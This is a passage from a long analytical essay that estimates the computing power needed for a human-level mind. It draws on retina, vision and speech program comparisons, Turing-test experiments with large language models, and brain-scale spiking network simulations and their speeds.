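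However, both networks are incomplete. They have been shown only a narrow range of images, they don't adapt to changing light, and they may miss correlations between cells. Carlsmith counts the networks as weak evidence that the brain needs more computing power than his range of 0.01 to 100 petaflop/s (10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s).

### Whether the retina resembles the cortex

Several retina specialists were fairly comfortable with scaling up estimates of computing power from the retina to the whole brain. Markus Meister told Carlsmith that the retina is not particularly simple, since it probably has around a hundred cell types and uses almost every known neurotransmitter.

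But signals in the retina mostly travel in one direction, while the cortex is full of loops. Retinal cells also have fewer connections, and the retina probably changes much less with experience. The last difference seems the most serious, because a system that meets the four conditions has to learn, and a model of the retina includes almost none of the computation needed for learning. Moravec replied that vision is so important to survival that evolution may have packed more computation into the retina than into average brain tissue. Both points could be true, and nobody has measured either well enough to say which matters more.

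### Hearing, the cerebellum and three commercial programs

In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil applied the method to hearing. Lloyd Watts and his colleagues had written software that reproduced some functions of the auditory system, including locating sounds. The software needed about 10^11 calculations per second. Kurzweil assumed that the corresponding tissue makes up 0.1 per cent of the brain, so his estimate for the whole brain was 0.1 petaflop/s (10^14), the same as Moravec's.

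Kurzweil also used a simulation of part of the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that helps to control movement. The simulation covered 10,000 neurons and took about 10^8 calculations per second, or 10,000 per neuron. For 10^11 neurons, that comes to 1 petaflop/s (10^15). The cerebellum has about 80 per cent of the brain's neurons, so it is a good sample if the estimate should be scaled up by neuron count. However, most of its neurons are tiny granule cells with few synapses each, which makes it a poor sample for scaling by synapses.

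Drexler used programs that did recognisably human tasks and compared each with a machine running at 1 petaflop/s, which cost about $150,000 in 2017. He then asked what share of a brain's activity would go to the same narrow task.

| Task | Program | FLOP/s at human speed | Assumed share of the brain | Implied petaflop/s for the brain (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting 10 images per second into 1,000 classes | Google's Inception | 10^10 | 0.1% | 0.01 (10^13) |
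| Transcribing speech | Baidu's Deep Speech 2 | 10^9 | 0.1% | 0.001 (10^12) |
| Translating one sentence per second | Google's neural translation system | 10^11 | 1% | 0.01 (10^13) |

These shares of the brain are guesses. For images, Drexler put the visual cortex at more than 10 per cent of the brain and supposed that the task would take about 1 per cent of that cortex. For translation, he counted vocabulary, grammar and idiom but not deeper understanding of the text.

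Drexler argued that his conclusion does not depend on accurate guesses about how much of the brain each task uses. For the brain's capacity to exceed 1 petaflop/s, sorting images would have to take less than 0.001 per cent of it, equivalent to about 860,000 average neurons. Transcribing speech would have to take less than a tenth of that. He found such small shares implausible across so many tasks, and concluded that a 1 petaflop/s machine probably equals or exceeds the brain's basic capacity.

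Drexler's argument is strongest for the specific tasks he considered, since it is hard to believe that the brain recognises speech with fewer than 86,000 neurons' worth of activity. It is weaker for the whole brain, because he deliberately left out the formation of long-term memories, and the rest of the brain may need more computation for its size than the parts he sampled. The programs he used also failed in situations that people handle easily.

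### Carlsmith's visual cortex

Carlsmith examined the vision comparison more closely. The early layers of image classifiers contain edge detectors like those in V1, the first cortical area to process images. In 2019, Santiago Cadena and colleagues used a classifier's internal features to predict the activity of V1 neurons in monkeys, and explained about half of the variation that depended on the image.

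However, most of the activity in V1 did not depend on the image. The image accounted for more than 15 per cent of the variation in only about half of the recorded neurons, and in those the average was about 28 per cent. Carlsmith's rough calculation suggests that classifiers explain at least 7 per cent of V1's total activity. In mice, V1 also responds to the animal's movements and to where the animal thinks it is in a maze.

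It is also unclear how much computation human-level vision would take. In one test, the accuracy of image-recognition programs fell by 40 to 45 percentage points when the photographs showed objects from unusual angles and in unusual places. People probably recognise well over 10,000 categories of object, some as specific as their own mug. A program that locates each object in a picture as well as identifying it can need 300 times as much computation as an efficient program that only classifies images.

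Carlsmith started with EfficientNet-B2, an image classifier that needs 10^10 FLOP per second to process ten images per second. To compare it with the brain, he chose values for the share of the visual cortex that does comparable work and for how much more computation the program would need to be as good as a person.

| Estimate | Share of visual cortex | Extra computation | petaflop/s for the brain (FLOP/s) |
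|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 10 times | 0.01 to 0.1 (10^13 to 10^14) |
| Middle | 1% | 100 times | 1 to 10 (10^15 to 10^16) |
| High | 0.3% | 1,000 times | 30 to 300 (3×10^16 to 3×10^17) |

He admits that he more or less made up both numbers, and he doubts that the first has a true value. He compares it to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates. That question may have no sensible answer, not even "at least a millionth". He therefore trusts these estimates even less than his counts of synaptic events, and takes them only as a weak sign that those counts aren't far too low.

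### The same comparisons with newer programs

Drexler's speech comparison is easy to repeat. In May 2025, Nvidia released Parakeet-TDT-0.6B-v2, a program that transcribes English. It has about 600 million adjustable weights and processes speech in steps of 80 milliseconds, or 12.5 per second. If it uses each weight once per step, at 2 FLOP per use, it needs roughly

6×10^8 × 2 × 12.5 = 1.5×10^10 FLOP/s

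Using Drexler's share of 0.1 per cent, the brain would need 0.015 petaflop/s (1.5×10^13 flop/s). That is 15 times his earlier result, but still far below 1 petaflop/s.

Scaling up from vision gives a very different answer. Meta's DINOv3, released in August 2025, turns images into general-purpose descriptions that other programs can use to classify objects, outline them or judge their distance. Its largest version has 6.7 billion weights and applies nearly all of them to each of the 256 patches in a small image. Processing ten images per second takes about 3.4×10^13 FLOP/s, so the same 0.1 per cent share implies 34 petaflop/s (3.4×10^16) for the whole brain. Using a version with 300 million weights, which Meta trained to imitate the largest one, lowers the estimate to about 1.5 petaflop/s (1.5×10^15).

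Since DINOv3 does more than Inception did, it should arguably count as a larger share of the brain. If the large version counts as 1 per cent, the whole brain would need 3.4 petaflop/s. That is still hundreds of times the estimate in Drexler's report, although human vision hasn't changed since then, so the method partly measures how large a program engineers can afford to run.

The choice of tasks may also make the estimate too low. Programmers in 1998 or 2019 could match a brain function only if the program ran on the computers of the time, so the functions they matched were probably those that need the least computation. With a program that could do everything a person does, there would be no need to guess what share of the brain a task uses. Large language models come closest to being such a program.

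## What it takes to pass a Turing test

Large language models are programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next token, which is roughly a short word or part of one. Some have passed versions of the Turing test, one of the four conditions in the original question. The maker of one of these models has published its size, so we can estimate how much computing power it used to pass.

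### Turing's game and its variants

In 1950, the mathematician Alan Turing described a game in which an interrogator exchanges written messages with a man and a woman who are out of sight. The man pretends to be the woman, and the interrogator has to decide which is which. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. According to *A Rigorous Turing Test* (2025), he had introduced a version based on chess in 1948, and in 1952 he proposed one with a single contestant but gave few details.

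Turing's criterion compares the machine with the person it replaces. In most modern versions the human contestant is not pretending to be anyone else, so the machine passes if judges can do no better than guess. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who are you?* that the often-quoted pass mark of fooling 30 per cent of judges in five minutes comes from a separate prediction about machines around the year 2000.

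In a two-party test, the judge talks to one contestant and decides whether it is human. In a three-party test, the judge talks to a person and a machine at the same time and has to decide which is the person. The three-party test is usually harder for the machine, because the judge can ask both the same question and compare their answers. Its result is also easier to interpret, because the judge has to reject one contestant and so can't pass every machine by always answering "human", as a two-party judge can.

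Turing mentioned five minutes of questioning, but he didn't specify whether the judges should be experts or what reward they should get for being right. Experimenters have made different choices, and these greatly affect the results.

### The three-party experiment

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen released the first results of their three-party test in 2025 and published an extended version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, in 2026. They recruited 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each participant played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the human contestant. The judge exchanged messages with both contestants in a split window for up to five minutes, and the software delayed the machine's replies to make their timing less suspicious. A typical conversation lasted 4.2 minutes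 and had eight messages.

Every language model received a prompt, written instructions to convince the judge that it was human. The prompt also contained the rules of the game and some recent news. In some games, the prompt also gave the model a persona, an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen chose this persona and their two main models because these had performed best in a trial of five prompts and seven models. They also included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, to check that the judges could recognise a weak opponent.

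The table shows how often judges picked the machine as the human, in 1,023 games.

| Machine | Undergraduates | Prolific | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

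With the persona, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 beat its human competitors, and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B did about as well as its own. The evidence that Llama passed is weaker, because the undergraduates picked it as the human only 45 per cent of the time. That is not significantly below half, but 108 games are too few to rule out a true rate of 40 per cent. Jones and Bergen suggest that the undergraduates may have been better judges because they could ask fellow students about campus slang and places to have lunch.

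According to Jones and Bergen, a machine can seem more human than a real person because judges compare each contestant with their own idea of how people and machines behave. Some judges picked ELIZA as the human because it was rude or sarcastic, which they didn't expect from an AI. A machine that breaks a judge's expectations of AI can therefore beat a real person who sounds formal.

### Longer conversations and better-motivated judges

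Jones and Bergen then ran the test again with 205 Prolific participants and 15-minute conversations. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5, so they used GPT-5 instead. Judges picked GPT-5 as the human 59 per cent of the time, Llama 56 per cent and ELIZA 17 per cent. In the shorter test, Prolific judges had picked Llama 65 per cent of the time. The drop could be due to chance, or longer conversations might help judges a little.

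Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected a model to do worse in Finnish because it would have had less text to learn from. They set no time limit and asked the model for a suitable prompt instead of writing a persona themselves. In 36 games, the judges' final choice was right 47 per cent of the time, wrong 44 per cent, and too uncertain to count in the rest. Many judges took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human, but only two of the 23 assessments that relied on it were correct.

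The Finnish test was much less strict than its game length of 30 to 100 minutes suggests. Participants had to question one person while answering another, and each judge asked only about five questions on average. The model also received the length of the human's answer so that it could match it. With 36 games, the judges' true accuracy could be anywhere from about 30 to 65 per cent.

Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025), in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, criticised the original five-minute experiment. Participants switched between judging and being judged, which may have confused them, and they got no bonus for being right. About a quarter of the verdicts on ELIZA were wrong, and Rahimov and colleagues think this suggests a problem with the experiment. They also think a machine should never score above 50 per cent in a properly run test.

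One experiment compared a two-minute, two-party test with a five-minute, three-party one. In the longer test, participants kept the same role, had to pass a short quiz on the rules, and earned an extra 50 cents if the judge was right. The researchers report that an off-the-shelf language model could pass a simple test but failed the more robust one. Because they changed several things at once, it is hard to tell whether the money, the quiz or the direct comparison between human and machine mattered most.

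Machines did even worse in two other three-party tests. Rahimov and colleagues report that in untimed conversations run by Temtsin and colleagues, judges recognised GPT-4 Turbo 97 per cent of the time. In a test by Restrepo Echavarría with conversations of about seven minutes, judges recognised ChatGPT-4 in nine games out of ten. Both models are older than GPT-4.5, so these results don't contradict Jones and Bergen's, but they are a reason not to assume that a model that passes in one format would pass in all of them.

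### The computing power a pass needs

OpenAI has not published the sizes of GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns during training. It is a dense model, which means that it uses every parameter for every token. At 2 FLOP per use, a token needs

2 × 4.05×10^11 = 8.1×10^11 FLOP.

At 10 tokens per second, Llama therefore needs about 8×10^12 FLOP/s, or 0.008 petaflop/s.

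That is faster than anyone talks. A person speaking at 150 words per minute produces about 3.3 tokens per second, if a token averages three-quarters of a word. At this speed Llama needs 0.003 petaflop/s (3×10^12). It needed less than that in the five-minute test, where messages could have at most 300 characters. Four messages of that length come to about 300 tokens in four minutes, or little more than one token per second.

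Reading takes about as much computation per token as writing. If the prompt had 3,000 tokens, reading it took about 2.4×10^15 FLOP, roughly ten times as much as writing the replies. The model can process the prompt before the conversation starts and keep the results. In total, a five-minute game would take about 3×10^15 FLOP, which an MI355X running at its rated 8-bit speed could do in less than a second if it had enough memory.

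Long conversations cost more, because the model compares each new token with all the earlier ones. In Llama, which has 126 layers that are each 16,384 numbers wide, this adds

4 × 126 × 16,384 = 8.3×10^6 FLOP

for every earlier token. After 10,000 tokens, which is nearly an hour of speech, this raises the cost of a new token by only about 10 per cent. At Llama's limit of about 128,000 tokens, or more than ten hours of speech, it raises the cost to 2.3 times the basic figure.

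Many newer models also generate hidden tokens to reason through a problem before they answer. If a model the size of Llama generated 100 hidden tokens for each token of its answer, it would need 0.27 petaflop/s (2.7×10^14 flop/s) to answer at the speed of human speech.

Other models need less computation than Llama because they use only some of their parameters for each token. Kimi K2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2025, has about a trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion for each token, so it needs about a thirteenth of Llama's computation per token.

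A small dense model can also imitate people fairly well. *The Collective Turing Test* (Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues, 2025) asked people to tell real group discussions from artificial ones. People found this harder when the artificial discussions came from Llama 3 70B, which has 70 billion parameters, than when they came from GPT-4o. But the participants could only read the discussions, and a model that fools readers may still fail under questioning.

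| Model and use | FLOP per token | Tokens per second | petaflop/s (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 6.4×10^10 | 10 | 0.0006 (6×10^11) |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.4×10^11 | 10 | 0.0014 (1.4×10^12) |
| Llama 3.1 405B at speaking speed | 8.1×10^11 | 3.3 | 0.003 (3×10^12) |
| The same after 128,000 tokens | 1.9×10^12 | 3.3 | 0.006 (6×10^12) |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 8.1×10^11 | 10 | 0.008 (8×10^12) |
| A model of that size with 10 hidden tokens per spoken one | 8.1×10^11 | 37 | 0.03 (3×10^13) |
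| The same with 100 hidden tokens | 8.1×10^11 | 337 | 0.27 (2.7×10^14) |

### Running a model and training it

Training Llama took vastly more computation than running it does. A common rule, which Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) use in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, is 6 FLOP per parameter for each token of training text. Two of these are for predicting the token, as when the model is running, and the other four are for working out how to adjust the parameters. Meta trained Llama on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the total was

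6 × 4.05×10^11 × 1.56×10^13 = 3.8×10^25 FLOP.

Llama would have to generate 10 tokens per second for about 150,000 years to use that much computation. Colossus 2 could do it in about ten hours at its rated speed, though large training runs usually reach less than half their hardware's rated speed.

A 30-year-old person has lived for about 10^9 seconds. If the brain is equivalent to 1 petaflop/s (10^15 FLOP per second), it has done about 10^24 FLOP, roughly a fortieth of the computation used to train Llama. By this rough comparison, a language model needs less computing power than a person to hold a conversation but much more to learn how. However, part of the person's learning happened through evolution, before birth, and nobody knows how much computation to count for that.

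The original question takes the software as given, so the figure for running a model answers it. That figure depends partly on training, though, because engineers can often train a small model for longer instead of building a larger one, and the small model then needs less computation for each conversation.

### What a pass implies for the hardware

Llama's 0.008 petaflop/s is slightly below the bottom of Carlsmith's range for the brain, 0.01 to 100 petaflop/s. It is 1/125 of his central figure and 1/20,000 of the median forecast on Metaculus. If a system that passed a five-minute test counted as a human-equivalent mind, nearly all the brain estimates would be far higher than necessary.

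A short Turing test can't establish a hardware threshold, because the result depends too much on the instructions and on the judges' expectations. Judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 36 per cent of the time without the persona and 73 per cent of the time with it, though the computation per token was practically the same. ELIZA, which needs almost no computing power, did about as well as GPT-4o without a persona. The test can only show that 0.008 petaflop/s is enough for a brief typed conversation with a stranger.

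The persona also reduces what the machine has to do. An introverted teenager can give short answers, not know things and lose interest in a subject without arousing suspicion. The prompt in the Finnish test even explicitly allowed the model to forget details and answer evasively. Most judges didn't press very hard. In Jones and Bergen's five-minute games, 61 per cent of conversations included small talk and only 12 per cent tested knowledge or reasoning. Few judges typed nonsense or told the contestant to ignore its instructions, but those who did were right most often.

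Jones and Bergen reply that all programs need instructions of some kind. They add that simple tricks can make a machine look plausible, but to pass a three-party test it must also seem more human than about half of its human opponents. This is a good defence of the result as a Turing test. It doesn't help much in estimating how much computing power a human mind needs, because the human opponents also show only a small part of what they can do in five minutes of small talk.

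Passing a longer test might take far more computing power. Barnett and Besiroglu assume that a judge gets a little evidence from each token. If each token from a machine shifts the natural logarithm of an ideal judge's odds by 0.01 on average, that judge would put the odds that the text came from a machine at nine to one after about 220 tokens. A human judge misses most of the evidence, so Barnett and Besiroglu divide the evidence per token by a "slowdown" factor, which they guess is probably between 10 and 290. With a factor of 50, the judge would need about 11,000 tokens, or nearly an hour of speech.

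Each token from a larger model trained on more text provides less evidence that a machine wrote it, but this evidence shrinks slowly. Barnett and Besiroglu use a scaling law that Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022, in which the avoidable part of a model's prediction error falls with the 0.34th power of its size and the 0.28th power of its training data. By this law, going undetected for ten times as long takes about three million times as much training computation and a model about 900 times as large. Scaling up Llama this much would raise the computing power needed to run it from 0.008 to about 7 petaflop/s (7×10^15 flop/s).

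This calculation is speculative and probably too pessimistic. Barnett and Besiroglu intend their method as an upper bound, because a machine can be as capable as a person and still be easy to recognise as a machine. The scaling law also covers only plain text prediction, not the later training and prompting that help a model to act a part. Llama passed the 15-minute test without being made any larger. But nobody has yet shown that it could last several hours against experts, so the computing power needed to run a model that passes such a test could easily be ten or a hundred times higher.

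A more basic objection is that imitating text is only one human ability. Turing wanted questions about almost any field of human endeavour, and expert judges would bring a test closer to that. Segersven and Henttonen describe a 2025 test among rock climbers in which the language model got the slang and the facts right but couldn't talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. Speech is also harder to imitate than typing. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), human judges correctly classified about 73 per cent of spoken dialogues.

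*In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (Gonçalves, 2025) argues that much of the usual criticism of the test, including that it is a poor benchmark, is unfair to Turing. Gonçalves blames Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote ELIZA, for an influential reinterpretation of the test. Even if he is right, the short versions that machines have passed cover little of what Turing had in mind, and they don't require a machine to retain anything it learns for as long as a week.

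### Stricter tests and a $20,000 bet

In 2002, the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet Ray Kurzweil that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. The stake is $20,000, and Kurzweil (2002) writes in *A wager on the Turing test* that the winnings will go to charity. The Long Now Foundation administers the bet.

Under the bet's rules, three judges each interview the computer and three people for two hours each. The computer has to convince at least two of the judges that it is human. The judges also rank all four contestants by how human they seem, and the computer's median rank must be at least as good as that of two of the people. The computer would have to imitate a person for six hours in total, while questioned by judges who know what to look for.

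In 2014, the organisers of a test in London announced that Eugene Goostman, a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, had passed. The Daily Dot pointed out that the test's five-minute conversations didn't meet the terms of the bet. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), Kurzweil wasn't impressed either. He posted a transcript of his own conversation with the chatbot and expected a long period of dubious claims before a real pass.

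Forecasters think Kurzweil will probably win. Matthew_Barnett's *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020), a Metaculus question about the bet, stood at 85 per cent in October 2025. A few months earlier, Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?*, a prediction market with far fewer participants, had stood at 60 per cent. For a "long, informed, adversarial" Turing test, the median forecast on Metaculus was May 2029.

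Wellyanto and colleagues made the test stricter with their Personal Imitation Game, in which the machine has to pass for a particular person in front of somebody who knows them. They built a system from ten years of one author's private messages and tested it on 20 of the author's friends and colleagues. The judges picked the real author in 13 of 20 games. In ten other games, the system competed against a friend who was also imitating the author, and judges preferred the system in seven. With so few games, neither result is distinguishable from chance.

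This game mostly tests how well a contestant imitates someone's style, although it sounds close to a test for emulation because the target is a specific person. Contestants chat for ten minutes about an assigned topic, such as rescuing a baby elephant from a skyscraper. The game assigns topics to keep out questions such as what one friend gave another for a birthday, but those questions would separate a copy of somebody's memories from a good imitation of their style, as in the diary example.

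*Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, 2026) compared 636 people with 37 AI systems on three language tasks and three vision tasks, including detecting objects and predicting where a person will look. In 72,191 tests, human or AI judges had to tell the people from the AI systems. These tasks cover more of what a brain does than small talk, but each is still narrow, and no single system has to do all of them while holding a conversation. If one did so for hours and expert judges couldn't tell it from a person, the computing power it used would be a much more useful figure than Llama's 0.008 petaflop/s.

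## Brain-scale simulations and their speed

In 2005, Eugene Izhikevich simulated a network with 10^11 neurons and almost 10^15 synapses, about as many as a human brain has. He used 27 ordinary 3-gigahertz processors, and one simulated second took 50 days, about 4.3 million times slower than real time. The cluster couldn't store that many synapses, so the program regenerated each neuron's random connections whenever it needed them. Izhikevich wanted to learn what a simulation of that size requires, and he admitted that one second of it added nothing significant to neuroscience.

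Since then, other teams have made large simulations much faster and based their wiring more closely on real brains.

### From a cat's cortex to a whole human brain

*Digital Twin Brain* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) surveys the main simulations up to 2021. IBM began with a mouse-sized network and by 2009 had reached 1.6 billion neurons and 8.87 trillion synapses, more than a cat's cortex has. The 2009 simulation ran 643 times slower than real time for each hertz of average firing rate, or about 12,000 times slower at the 19 hertz the survey lists. Henry Markram of the Blue Brain Project publicly called IBM's comparison with a cat a hoax, because the simulated neurons were points without branches.

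In 2012, IBM simulated 65 billion neurons with Compass, a program that imitates the company's TrueNorth chip. Later that year, IBM simulated 530 billion neurons, about six times as many as a human brain has. But each simulated neuron had only about 250 synapses, and the network did nothing like thinking.

In 2013, a German and Japanese team simulated 1.86 billion neurons on Japan's K computer, taking about 41 minutes per simulated second. Six years later, Jun Igarashi and colleagues simulated a larger network almost eight times as fast, using fewer of the same machine's processors. Tadashi Yamazaki's group then used the K computer to simulate a cerebellum with 68 billion neurons. The survey reports that this run took 416 seconds per simulated second, but other accounts put it at 578. Cerebellar neurons average about 85 synapses each, so a human-sized cerebellum has fewer synapses than IBM's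 cat-scale simulation.

Two Chinese projects have simulated all 86 billion neurons of a human brain. *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2022; published in *Nature Computational Science* in 2024) describes a run on 14,012 graphics processors (GPUs). The run described in *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) used most of the LineShine supercomputer and included 100 trillion synapses, twice as many as the earlier run.

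The table also includes a much more detailed model of the mouse cortex, which ran on Fugaku in 2025. Peak speeds for the older machines are calculated from their processor counts and use different numerical precisions. A dash means there is no confirmed figure.

| Run | Neurons | Synapses | Neuron model | Machine | Peak petaflop/s (FLOP/s) | Simulated time | Real-time factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
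| Izhikevich, 2005 | 100 billion | almost 10^15 | Point | 27 processors | 0.0002 (2×10^11) | 1 s | 4.3 million |
| IBM, cat scale, 2009 | 1.6 billion | 8.87 trillion | Point | Blue Gene/P | 0.5 (5×10^14) | – | 643 per hertz |
| IBM Compass, 2012 | 65 billion | 16 trillion | Point | Blue Gene/Q | 3.4 (3.4×10^15) | 0.5 s | 388 |
| IBM Compass, late 2012 | 530 billion | 137 trillion | Point | Sequoia | 20 (2×10^16) | – | 1,542 |
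| K computer, 2013 | 1.86 billion | 11.1 trillion | Point | K | 10.6 (10^16) | 1 s | 2,482 |
| Igarashi, 2019 | 6.04 billion | 24.5 trillion | Point | K | 8.1 (8×10^15) | 1 s | 322 |
| Human-scale cerebellum | 68 billion | about 6 trillion | Point | K | 10.6 (10^16) | – | 416 to 578 |
| Lu and colleagues | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | Point | 14,012 GPUs | 126 (1.3×10^17) | 4 s | 65 to 119 |
| Mouse cortex, 2025 | 9 million | 26 billion | Compartmental | Fugaku | about 450 (4.5×10^17) | – | – |
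| Feng and colleagues | 86 billion | 100 trillion | Point | LineShine | 2,220 (2.2×10^18) | – | – |

The fastest confirmed simulation of a network of 86 billion neurons ran 65 times slower than real time. Simulations of smaller networks have run in real time, including one in 2019 of a cat-sized cerebellum with a billion neurons.

### One scientist's brain on 14,012 GPUs

Lu and colleagues based their model on the brain of Jianfeng Feng, the project's senior author. They scanned him with MRI and divided the image into 23,863 cubes, called voxels, each three millimetres across. They assigned more neurons to voxels with more grey matter, and gave the cerebellum 69 billion neurons and the cortex 16 billion.

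They connected the voxels using diffusion MRI, which detects water moving along bundles of nerve fibres. It shows roughly how strongly two places are linked, but not which way the signals travel. Within each cortical voxel, they used a layered circuit based on the cat visual cortex. None of these sources shows which neuron connects to which, so the program drew the individual connections at random, in proportions that matched the scans.

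The neurons are leaky integrate-and-fire point neurons. Each has about 1,000 inputs in the cortex and 100 in the cerebellum, though Lu and colleagues acknowledge that a real neuron may have 10,000. Signals arrive without the delays that long fibres cause, and the synapses never change. The stated inputs add up to about 24 trillion connections, half the published 47.8 trillion. The two figures match if each connection is counted twice, once for each of the two kinds of receptor it acts through.

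The simulation advances in steps of one millisecond. In each step:

1. Every GPU updates the voltages of its own neurons and lists the ones that fired.
2. It sends this list to the other GPUs that need it and meanwhile adds up the effects of spikes from its own neurons.
3. It waits for the lists from elsewhere and adds those effects too.
4. When all the GPUs have finished, the next millisecond begins.

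The simulation therefore runs only as fast as its slowest GPU. To reduce waiting, the team placed neurons that exchange many spikes on the same GPU, which cut the heaviest traffic between GPUs by about half. They also divided the GPUs into groups. Each GPU sends spikes directly to others in its group, and a "bridge" GPU forwards spikes meant for other groups. This reduces the number of separate messages to roughly the square root of what it would otherwise be.

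Simulating one second of brain time took 65 seconds at an average of 7 spikes per neuron per second, 78.8 seconds at 15 spikes, and 118.8 seconds at 30. These timings come from the last 0.8 seconds of a four-second run. The software's undated documentation, Digital Twin Brain, gives a slowdown factor of 560, perhaps for an earlier version.

The simulation was slow partly because its wiring was realistic. When the team connected each voxel of a smaller model to only two neighbours, it ran much faster, because each GPU had to send spikes to at most two others. Speed records set with simple wiring are therefore a poor guide to how fast a realistic brain simulation would run.

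### What the model was compared with

The team compared the model with Feng's functional MRI, which tracks blood oxygen as an indirect sign of brain activity. At rest, the correlation between the simulated and real signals averaged 0.93. But the team had adjusted synapse strengths voxel by voxel to follow those same signals, so the result shows that the model is flexible enough to fit them. They did this on a smaller network of 200 million neurons, then applied the adjusted strengths to the full one.

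In a second, harder test, Feng looked at pictures and rated how pleasant he found them. The team worked out what input the model's primary visual cortex would need to match his recorded activity there, fed it in, and let the signals spread. The average correlation across the brain fell to 0.53, and it was only 0.35 in the brainstem. The team could also use the model's activity to predict Feng's ratings in 30 trials, with a correlation of 0.575. But the input came from recordings of Feng's own brain during the same trials and may already have contained information about his ratings, so this result is weaker evidence than it seems.

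Functional MRI is also a very coarse standard. An average cortical voxel in the model holds about 830,000 neurons, and the scanner gives one value for all of them every 0.8 seconds. A huge number of different networks would produce the same values.

### LineShine, Fugaku and JUPITER

CerebroSim also builds its network from MRI data and uses leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, but it includes signal delays. Feng and colleagues left out plasticity because too little is known to set its parameters across a whole brain. On 18,432 nodes, or separate computers, CerebroSim sustained 24.4 petaflop/s (2.4×10^16), about 1 per cent of their rated peak. The main computation took around 2,900 seconds, but calculating a real-time factor also requires knowing how much brain time it covered.

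To save memory, CerebroSim can regenerate synapses from a random recipe, as Izhikevich did in 2005. In a test on part of the brain, regeneration and a more compact index together cut memory use to 22 per cent of the original. Regeneration works only if the wiring is random and fixed. It can't recreate a particular person's synapses, because experience has shaped them and no short recipe would reproduce them.

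The mouse cortex simulation models far fewer neurons in far more detail. According to the Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle that supplied much of the data, the model's neurons have branches, many compartments and ion channels, and are spread over 86 connected regions. Feng and colleagues report that the run used 145,728 of Fugaku's nodes and reached an estimated 7.3 petaflop/s (7.3×10^15), less than 2 per cent of those nodes' peak. A human brain has about 9,600 times as many neurons as this model. Running all of them in the same detail and at the same speed would take a machine with a rated peak of about 4 million petaflop/s (4×10^21), if the software scaled perfectly.

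A network on the scale of the human cortex, with 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections, has been projected to run on JUPITER, a European supercomputer in Jülich, Germany. Futurism's *Computer Brain* reports that a team demonstrated this. Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, ran their scaling tests on another machine, Leonardo, with up to 1,024 GPUs and about 230 million neurons. For larger networks, they built the share that a few GPUs would hold and measured its memory use and construction time, without simulating any activity. The results are good evidence that the network would fit on JUPITER, but they don't include a measured speed.

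### Small circuits that outrun the brain

The standard speed test is Tobias Potjans and Markus Diesmann's 2014 model of one square millimetre of cortex. The model has about 77,000 point neurons and 300 million synapses. *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) lists the best results on different hardware.

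| Year | Hardware | Real-time factor |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | SpiNNaker, 12 boards | 1.00 |
| 2022 | Two computers with ordinary server processors | 0.53 |
| 2023 | One RTX 4090 graphics card | 0.27 |
| 2023 | 35 boards of reprogrammable chips | 0.05 |
| 2026 | Four Graphcore AI chips | 0.044 |

On ordinary processors, GPUs and SpiNNaker, the improvements mostly followed better hardware. Updating a point neuron takes very little arithmetic, and processors spend most of their time waiting for synapse data and for spikes from elsewhere. The two fastest systems reduced this waiting. One uses reprogrammable chips with dedicated circuits for routing spikes, and the other uses Graphcore chips, in which each core has its own fast memory.

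Schöfmann and colleagues arranged the Graphcore cores in a grid. Each core stores only the synapses that run from one group of neurons to another. The program lists the neurons that fire in each group and sends the list to one core in each receiving group. That core looks up the neurons' synapses and adds their effects, and the receiving group's cores then combine their totals. The system simulated 15 minutes of activity in about 40 seconds, 22.7 times faster than real time.

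At that speed, the chips have 4.4 microseconds to compute each 0.1-millisecond step of simulated time. Adding hardware doesn't necessarily make the simulation faster. When the team doubled the number of chips to eight, it slowed to 15.6 times real time.

Connecting many of these small circuits makes the problem harder, and a brain with 10^14 synapses has as many synapses as 330,000 of them. Golosio and colleagues also simulated 32 areas of a macaque's cortex, each reduced to a one-millimetre patch, with 4.13 million neurons in total. The simulation ran about 15 times slower than real time on 32 older GPUs, one for each patch.

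### What neuromorphic machines have demonstrated

Neuromorphic hardware is meant to avoid these delays. Its makers usually advertise the number of neurons it could hold, but the networks it has run are often much smaller.

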